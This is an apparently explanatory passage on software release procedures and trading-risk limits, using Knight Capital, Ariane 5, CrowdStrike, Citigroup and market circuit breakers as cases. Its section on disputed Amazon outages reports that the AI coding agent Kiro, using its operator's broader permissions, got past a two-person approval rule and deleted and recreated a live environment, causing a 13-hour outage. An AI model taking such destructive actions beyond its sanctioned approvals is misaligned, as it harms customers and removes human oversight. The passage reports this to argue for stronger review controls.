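Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they can send. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

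### Ariane 5

The code that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 had worked well on Ariane 4. It failed because Ariane 5 flew differently, whereas Knight's old code failed because someone had altered it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's movement and orientation.

One function of Ariane's inertial reference system aligned its sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, engineers could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

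The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a number that stayed within the limit on the older rocket could exceed it on the new one. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the number exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down less than a tenth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

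The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a flight path. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so the supplier did not test for it.

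A full simulation of the Ariane 5 flight was the other main chance to find the fault. In 1992 the project team decided to use simulated inertial units in these tests instead of real ones, partly because it considered the real units already qualified. The inquiry board accepted the reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

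The project's partners had agreed at several levels which variables to protect, and the review process included outside experts. But the source code did not explain why three variables were unprotected, and the board thought the volume of documents had effectively hidden the assumption behind that decision from outsiders. It recommended that reviewers examine the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that the required verifications had been done. It also objected to the project's view that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

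### CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike's trust in an automated check of its updates helped cause one of the largest computer outages on record. Its Falcon sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update sent more than 8 million Windows machines into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

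CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released rules for detecting new kinds of attack without these stages. CrowdStrike classed the rules as configuration data rather than code and designed them for quick release, but a rule file could still crash a computer.

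CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch that automated tests had missed. In February the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, each of which the sensor would compare with a value describing activity on the computer, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then didn't need to look up the missing value. Every rule in the automated tests had a wildcard there, and so did the rules released in March and April. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read past the end of its list.

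An automated validator had checked the new rule before its release. Both the rule and the validator were based on a definition in which the sensor supplied 21 values, so the validator was not an independent check, even though it was separate software. Loading the file on a single test computer would have been a better check, because the computer would have crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for releasing the file: the tests the company had run in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier rules. None of these was evidence about how a rule that used the 21st field would behave.

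CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not restore those already crashing. It took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be online again.

The company has since corrected the mismatch and now tests every field with a non-wildcard value. It also releases detection rules in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. Delaying a rule leaves computers unprotected from the attack it detects, but a first stage could be short. The July fault crashed computers so quickly that even an hour's trial on a few hundred machines would have revealed it.

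### The disputed outages at Amazon

News reports have linked several Amazon outages to AI coding tools. Amazon disputes much of the reporting, and most of the publicly known internal evidence comes from journalists' descriptions of leaked documents.

The earliest incident was in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times*, whose report The Decoder summarises, that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. They said Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needed approval from two people, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of the coverage, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

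Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

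The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Both involve access that was too broad, and Amazon does not dispute in its reply that Kiro made the change. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment. An engineer might have hesitated, but there are no public figures on how often agents and engineers make such mistakes. The remedy is similar whether the agent or the engineer is more to blame, and Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems.

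In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for about six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the note, the later one with the reference to AI deleted.

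The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon said publicly that the week's incidents were unrelated, that none involved code written by AI, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

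If Amazon's account is right, a rule requiring senior approval for AI-written code would not have prevented any of the four incidents. The engineer who trusted the wiki advice made a commission error that such a rule might never have covered. Amazon's 90-day "code safety reset" looks more useful. According to NDTV, which cites a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, it requires two reviews before any change to 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems. This requirement is based on the damage a change could do, so nobody has to establish how much of the change came from an AI tool.

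### Whether human review keeps pace with AI-written code

A rule that every change needs a reviewer works only if there are enough reviewers. Suppose a team can review 500 changes a week and receives 600. After ten weeks, 1,000 changes are waiting, which is two weeks' work, and the queue is still growing. The firm then has to slow down its programmers, find more reviewers or review less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that mostly chose to review less. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. Since early 2025, the number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 and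 the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the human-review figures to every 100 changes at the start, on the assumption that all the comparisons begin in the same period.

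| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more changes than before, while the number that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold.

The cause seems to have been volume rather than carelessness in reviewing AI's work. He and colleagues compared AI-authored changes with others by the same developer in the same month, and found that the AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review. Since the mandate, the AI-authored changes had also received about 9% more comments and taken about 20% longer to go from first review to completion.

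Less review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many human approvals may never have caught much. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and outages, and they could easily miss a slow-acting fault. Knight's 2005 change to its share counter would have appeared safe by these measures, since it did no damage for seven years. The company studied was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so other firms may have different results.

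*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. For changes with no trace of AI, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%. For AI-written changes it was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%, so their changes were already reviewed less often than others' before they had fleets to run. The share fell less, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout the period.

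Programmers disagree about whether a person must review every software change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, links those loads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. Others insist that a person must approve every change. He and colleagues suggest that firms decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that nobody reads. A firm could base that decision on the ratings it used to set the system's permissions. For example, a change to a button's colour can go through on automated checks, while a change to the code that sends payments should wait for a person to review it.

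### A release procedure

The four cases suggest six steps.

| Step | Failures it could have stopped or limited | Failures it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dead code | Knight, which would have had no Power Peg to start; Ariane 5, which did not need the alignment function in flight | CrowdStrike, whose faulty feature was new and in use |
| Retest reused code under new conditions | Ariane 5; Knight, if it had retested in 2005; CrowdStrike, if it had tested a specific value in the 21st field | Amazon's December outage, on either account |
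| Require a second reviewer | Knight's missed server; probably Amazon's December outage | Ariane 5, which had many reviewers |
| Compare all machines with the approved version | Knight | CrowdStrike, which sent every machine the same faulty file |
| Release in stages | CrowdStrike, which would have crashed only the first group of machines | Knight; Ariane 5, which was a single rocket |
| Rehearse rollback | Knight's attempted repair | Ariane 5, which had no time to recover |

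A firm should **remove dead code** in a separate release. Knight planned to delete Power Peg and install its replacement together, so the server that missed the update kept the old code and didn't get the new code. If Knight had deleted Power Peg a month earlier and checked the result, a later mistake with the new code would have been much less dangerous. A new flag would also have helped, because a server with the old code would probably have ignored or rejected it. Deleting code is somewhat risky because other programs may depend on it, as one of Knight's did on the share counter. The Ariane project kept the alignment function partly because it was reluctant to change software that worked. The firm should therefore test a deletion as it would any other change.

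Retesting has to start from the assumptions in the old code. For each input, an engineer writes down the range the code can handle and the range it will meet in its new use. For Ariane 5's horizontal velocity, the two ranges would not have matched. The tests should then use values at and just beyond the edges of these ranges, including settings nobody has used yet.

The second reviewer should compare the result with what the firm intended. At Knight, that would have meant checking all eight servers rather than asking the technician whether he had finished. For a change to critical code, the reviewer also needs to know the reasons behind it, or an assumption can stay hidden, as one did on Ariane 5. Software should enforce the requirement for a second reviewer. Kiro was reportedly subject to a two-person rule, but its operator's permissions allowed it to bypass the rule.

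A program should check that each server has the approved code. It can calculate a short fingerprint, or hash, from all the code on a server, and any change to the code will almost certainly produce a different hash. A server should not start if its hash differs from that of the approved version. The check should also cover settings, because at Knight Capital the way an order was handled depended on a flag.

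**The size of the first stage** depends on how rare a fault the firm wants to find. If a fault affects a share p of machines, the chance that at least one of the first n machines will show it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that crashes every machine will show up on the first one. If a fault affects only one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and the firm would need about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance. The firm also has to run the trial long enough for the fault to appear, since a trial from the 5th to the 12th won't reveal a fault in month-end processing.

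**Rollback** can fail because the old version is no longer safe. Knight's old code did no harm on 31 July because no orders used the flag until the next morning. A rehearsal on a copy of the system, with the flagged orders still coming in, would have exposed this. CrowdStrike's rollback was quick but could not reach machines that kept crashing, so a rehearsal should include machines in the state the fault would leave them in. Rollback also cannot reverse trades or payments that have already gone out, so staff should stop the system before repairing it.

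### Staging a change to the payment agent

Suppose the company with the supplier-payment agent wants to install a new version of the agent's language model. The current version gets 0.4% of its 10,000 monthly invoices wrong, as in the earlier example. The company doesn't know that the new version gets 4% wrong (also an illustrative figure).

If the company switched completely to the new version, the agent would make about 400 wrong payments in the first month, worth $824,000 at the average invoice value. Instead, the company gives the new version 100 invoices, and staff check each one before paying it. At $10 a check, this costs $1,000. The company should set a rule for when to stop the release before it sees the results.

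| Stop the release if staff find | Chance of stopping the bad version (4% wrong) | Chance of stopping a version no worse than the old one (0.4% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more errors | 98% | 33% |
| 2 or more errors | 91% | 6% |
| 3 or more errors | 77% | 0.8% |

Stopping at two errors is reasonable, but the bad version would still get through about one time in eleven. The next stage should therefore also be small, perhaps 500 invoices, with staff checking them in the same way.

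These percentages hold only if staff notice every error and the 100 invoices are typical of the rest. If 2% of the company's invoices are in a foreign currency, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and the company could approve the new version without having seen it convert euros into dollars. The company should deliberately include some foreign-currency invoices in the first stage, along with a few forged ones and any other kinds the new version was meant to handle differently.

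## Order and position limits inside a trading firm

Even a careful release procedure will miss some faults, so trading firms also limit what their systems can send to an exchange. These limits mainly reduce the loss per uncaught error, the last term of the expected-loss formula. They also guard against human mistakes, such as typing a number into the wrong box.

### The path of an order

An order starts with a trader or a trading algorithm and goes into an order management system. An execution algorithm usually splits it into smaller orders, and a router sends these to exchanges. Different limits apply at different points along this path.

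| Limit | Where it acts | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or basket size | Order management system | A mistyped quantity | Many orders that are each below the limit |
| Price collar | Before an order leaves the firm | An order priced far from the market | An unwanted order at a normal price |
| Message rate | Router | A program stuck in a loop | A few very large orders |
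| Position limit | A desk's or account's holdings | A build-up of small trades | An error spread over several accounts |
| Firm-wide capital limit | All desks together | Exposure the firm can't afford | Losses within the limit |
| Kill switch | All unexecuted orders | Further trading | Trades already made |

A hard limit automatically blocks an order, and the trader can't override the block. A soft limit displays a warning that the trader can dismiss, so it suits orders that are unusual but often genuine.

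Firms need limits both before and after an algorithm splits an order. Knight Capital checked customers' orders before they reached its router, but in 2012 the router turned 212 genuine orders into millions. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with those that had entered it. Knight's price collar, which allowed prices up to 9.5% from the best available, didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. If an order is too large from the start, the firm has to check the total before an algorithm cuts it into thousands of pieces, because each piece will look normal.

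### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup's London trading arm for an error on 2 May 2022. The details come from each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order management system had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

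The trader checked only one field, which should have displayed the basket's value. The system calculated this value by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so it used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected $58 million. Other fields on the screen displayed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard limits and the rest for soft ones. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The basket had triggered a $100 million soft limit on its total value, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and didn't show the basket's value because market data was missing. A final box showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader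 clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares per order | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began to trade, then suspended by automatic controls | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Selling began at 08:56, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, saw an unexpected and fast-growing short position, and went back to the order. After several attempts, the trader cancelled it at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

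The staff responsible for monitoring were not the first to find the error. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. That desk was calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

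The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses going back to 2018, many of which the PRA or Citigroup's own auditors had already pointed out.

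### Why blocking most of the basket was not enough

Citigroup's controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the 42 orders still free to trade were worth $24.6 billion, 424 times what the trader had meant to sell. The firm lost about 3.4% on the shares it sold. At that rate, selling the rest would have cost about $840 million. Heavier selling might have increased the loss by pushing prices down further, or reduced it by triggering more trading suspensions. The algorithm was set to spread the sale over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error.

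The hard limits failed to stop the whole basket because they applied to each order separately. With a limit of $2 billion per order, 349 orders could total $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup later cut this limit to $250 million, but 349 orders could still total $87 billion.

The more important change was a new hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had operated under a limit of this kind since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. A hard limit of 95% of a share's average daily trading volume would also have prevented it. Citigroup already applied that limit to orders sent straight to the router, but not to those sent through its algorithms.

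Blocking part of a genuine basket can also leave the firm with an incomplete hedge. It is safer to hold back the whole basket until someone has checked it.

The missing index price disabled both the field the trader relied on and the figure in the basket warning. A system that can't calculate an order's value should block the order, since the value could be anything. The pop-up also needed a better design, such as one that put the basket's total at the top and made the trader retype it before continuing. Citigroup's auditors had found in 2020 that managers did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. If traders dismiss nearly every warning, either the limit is too low or they have stopped reading the warnings.

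### What Knight's $2 million limit could have done

Knight's $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares built up could not stop any orders. Its long and short positions, $3.5 billion and $3.15 billion, grew over 45 minutes at an average of:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about one second. The table shows the estimated loss if the orders had stopped sooner, assuming a loss of about 7% of the position, as in Knight's $460 million loss on $6.65 billion.

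| Trading stops after | Position | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

If Knight had lost money at a steady pace, it would still have lost about $51 million even if someone had taken only five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the router. The real pace was probably uneven. An automatic limit could have kept the loss far smaller, but it would have had to count orders already at the exchanges, because those could still trade after the router stopped. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count them.

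Enforcing the $2 million limit might have stopped legitimate trading. The account also held positions from ordinary business for short periods, and the limit would have blocked trades if these positions sometimes exceeded $2 million. Knight would have needed to check the account's history before enforcing the limit.

### The rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that:

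- block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit
- block orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or that look like duplicates

With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls, so it can't rely on a customer's own limits alone. The broker must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

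Knight had reviewed its controls and signed a certificate before its failure. According to the SEC, the initial review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This kind of review is poor at finding missing controls. In the certificate, the chief executive stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation, but correct wording would not have stopped the orders.

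In the EU and the UK, the main requirements come from MiFID II, the EU's law on investment markets, and its standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6. Firms must have limits on price, order value, volume and the number of messages, and monitor their trading in real time. Article 12 of RTS 6, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, also requires a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. Compliance staff must be in contact with someone who can use it. Each year, firms must assess their own systems, controls and stress tests and write a validation report.

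A kill function can't reverse trades. After Citigroup's trader cancelled the basket, the firm still had to deal with the $1.4 billion of shares it had already sold. US, EU and UK rules let firms choose most of their limits, so a firm can have every required type of control and still set the limits too high to help.

### What supervisors have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, usually adjusted for the type of algorithm and asset. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

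The weaknesses were mostly in how firms oversaw the controls. Some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some annual self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The FCA required two firms to give attestations, which are formal commitments to improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

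These results are encouraging, but the FCA relied on the firms' documents, a data request and meetings, and published no figures on how many bad orders the limits had stopped. The ten specialist trading firms may also differ from large banks, which often pass orders through several older systems.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, began a wider review of these controls after the May 2022 crash. It sent questionnaires to a sample of firms (ESMA, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had the controls, but implementation and governance often differed and were not always robust.

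ESMA responded with its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing treats hard limits as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that ESMA wants firms to justify their limits with quantitative evidence and to check cumulative totals, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting an order, as the payment agent could by splitting an invoice.

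### The cost of limits that are too tight

A limit that blocks a genuine order can also cause a loss. Suppose a bank buys $100 million of shares from a client and a limit delays its hedge for an hour. If the market falls 2% in that hour, the bank loses $2 million.

In November 2020, Citigroup bought a $12.5 million basket from a client, and the trader set up a hedge. A recent software change was supposed to apply price limits only to clients' orders, but it also applied them to the firm's own. As a result, the hedge went through too slowly, and the firm suffered a minor loss. The trader had closed a pop-up about the price limits because such messages appeared frequently.

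A limit can also lead a firm to execute one of two paired orders without the other. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A firm should therefore link such orders so that a limit stops or releases them together.

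Volatile markets make a fixed price limit much more restrictive. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order if the share's price moved 5% after the order arrived. If price changes over an order's life follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the chance of a 5% move is about 0.09%, so a basket of orders in 349 shares would have 0.3 suspensions on average. If the standard deviation triples to 4.5%, the chance rises to about 27%, and the control would suspend about 93 orders. Raising the limit to 15% would bring the average back to 0.3.

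Citigroup raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile. That may have been reasonable, but nobody reviewed the limit for the next two years. In the example, once markets had calmed down, a 15% move would be ten standard deviations, so the control would almost never be triggered. On 2 May 2022 it suspended only eight of the orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold. A temporary increase should have an expiry date, after which the old limit returns unless someone justifies keeping the new one.

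### Setting limits from past orders

To set limits, a firm can start with a record of its past orders, leaving out known errors so that the limits don't allow for them. The record should include some volatile periods. Suppose a desk sent 5,000 baskets last year, of which 99% were below $150 million and the largest was $1.2 billion.

A soft limit of $150 million would have produced 50 warnings, about one a week, which traders would probably read. If 30% of baskets were above $50 million, a soft limit at that level would have produced 1,500 warnings, or six every trading day, and traders would soon learn to dismiss them.

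The hard limit also depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. A limit of $1.5 billion would have allowed every basket in the record, but if an error costs 3.4% of the amount traded, as Citigroup's did, a mistaken basket of that size would cost $51 million. A desk that can afford to lose only $30 million needs a hard limit of about $880 million. A second, authorized person could release the few genuine baskets above that limit, which is safer than raising it for everyone.

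Some errors would still get through. A trader who adds a zero to a $60 million basket would enter a $600 million order, which is below the hard limit and would trigger only the soft one. The firm could set lower hard limits for traders or products that never need large orders. It should also set a limit relative to each share's daily trading volume, because a $20 million order may be a tiny fraction of a day's trading in one share and several days' trading in another.

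Firms also have to control who can change a limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum value in their quoting system without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of these were increases, but if traders can change a hard limit themselves, they can override it as they would a soft one.

The firm should then send deliberately wrong orders through a test copy of the whole system, from the trader's screen to the connection with the exchange. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time. In January 2021 it switched off some checks in its router because another system already performed them, and a software bug also disabled the router's control on duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. Citigroup's monitoring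 staff received no alert because the disabled control should have triggered it. The exchange noticed the problem, and the router had generated more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it.

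## Halting a whole market

A trading firm's limits cover only its own orders. If a hundred firms each sell a modest amount for the same reason at the same moment, every order can pass its firm's checks while the market collapses. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which stop trading for everyone. Exchanges adopted these after the crash of October 1987.

### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

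Portfolio insurance was a strategy for putting a floor under the value of a fund's shares. A computer model told the fund to sell as prices fell and buy back as they rose. In one simple version, the fund holds shares worth:

m × (fund value − floor)

Suppose a fund has $150 million, all in shares, with a floor of $100 million and a multiplier m of 3. If the market falls 10%, the fund is worth $135 million and the rule allows only $105 million of shares, so it sells $30 million. After another 10% fall it sells $21 million more. Funds usually sold index futures, contracts that track a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

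The strategy works if somebody will buy the $30 million at roughly the current price. One fund could safely assume that, but by October 1987 investors had insured at least $60 billion of shares this way. If every fund sold 20% of its shares after a 10% fall, as in the example, they would sell $12 billion in total. The market fell about 10% between 14 and 16 October. According to the *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms* (1988), known as the Brady report, the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by that Friday evening, so other traders could expect much more selling on Monday.

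On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and just under $2 billion of shares. Their sales pushed futures below the value of the underlying shares, so arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. This spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange, and the lower share prices triggered more futures sales under the insurers' models.

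Users had judged liquidity by trading volume on ordinary days. Much of that volume came from dealers who held positions briefly and lacked the capital to absorb billions of dollars of one-way selling. Grossman (1988) pointed out that when funds buy protection as options, the price of the options reveals how much protection they want. Funds following private formulas gave no such signal, so nobody knew how much selling a fall in prices would trigger, and nobody set money aside to buy.

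The Brady report concluded that bad trade figures and proposed tax changes started the decline, that mechanical selling by a few institutions accelerated it, and that other traders then sold in anticipation. It treated shares, options and futures as effectively one market and recommended circuit breakers coordinated across all three.

Researchers still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Roll (1988) found that 19 of 23 national markets fell more than 20% that October and that the US fall was among the smallest, although the strategy was used mainly in the United States. The insurers' $6 billion of sales on the 19th were also only about 0.2% of the value of US shares. Gennotte and Leland (1990) proposed that such small sales might have mattered because buyers could not distinguish sales by formula from sales by investors with bad news, so they demanded much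 lower prices. Leland was not neutral, since he had helped to invent portfolio insurance, but his theory hardly exonerates it. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American crash, but it cannot explain why markets that barely used it fell further.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The fullest official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. The group set its algorithm to sell at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

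The algorithm treated volume as a sign of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, who hold positions for seconds or minutes, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. If such traders pass 10,000 contracts among themselves, a 9% rule lets the algorithm sell another 900, even though no new buyer wants to hold them. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

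The futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling for longer. Many automated firms had stopped trading because the prices looked wrong, which left only placeholder quotes that nobody expected to use. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash. This could hurt traders who had bought at a crash price and resold at a normal one, because the purchase could be cancelled while the sale stood. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because it required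 a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%.

Critics think the official account put too much weight on one seller. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange replied that the seller made up less than 9% of volume while it was trading, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, emphasise that arbitrage between the futures and related markets broke down about a minute before the worst of the fall, which cut the seller off from buyers elsewhere. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 report had not mentioned, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. But the authorities also say he switched off his main program some minutes before the low, so he may have weakened the market without causing the plunge.

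### How the halts and price bands work

The US market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. The last column assumes a close of 6,000.

| Fall | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Index level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues | 5,580 |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues | 5,220 |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | 4,800 |

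The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares. For large companies' shares priced above $3, trades may not take place more than 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. This band doubles near the close. If the average is $50, the band normally runs from $47.50 to $52.50. When sellers' best offer falls to $47.50, buyers have 15 seconds to take everything on offer there. If they don't and the sellers don't withdraw, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

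The band moves with the price, so a steady decline can continue without triggering a pause. Suppose the $50 share falls 60 cents a minute for ten minutes, to $44, a loss of 12%. The average over the last five minutes is $45.50, which puts the lower limit at about $43.20. The limit may be slightly higher, because the reference price changes only when the average has moved by 1%, but the share is still above it and trading does not pause.

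### What happened when halts were tested

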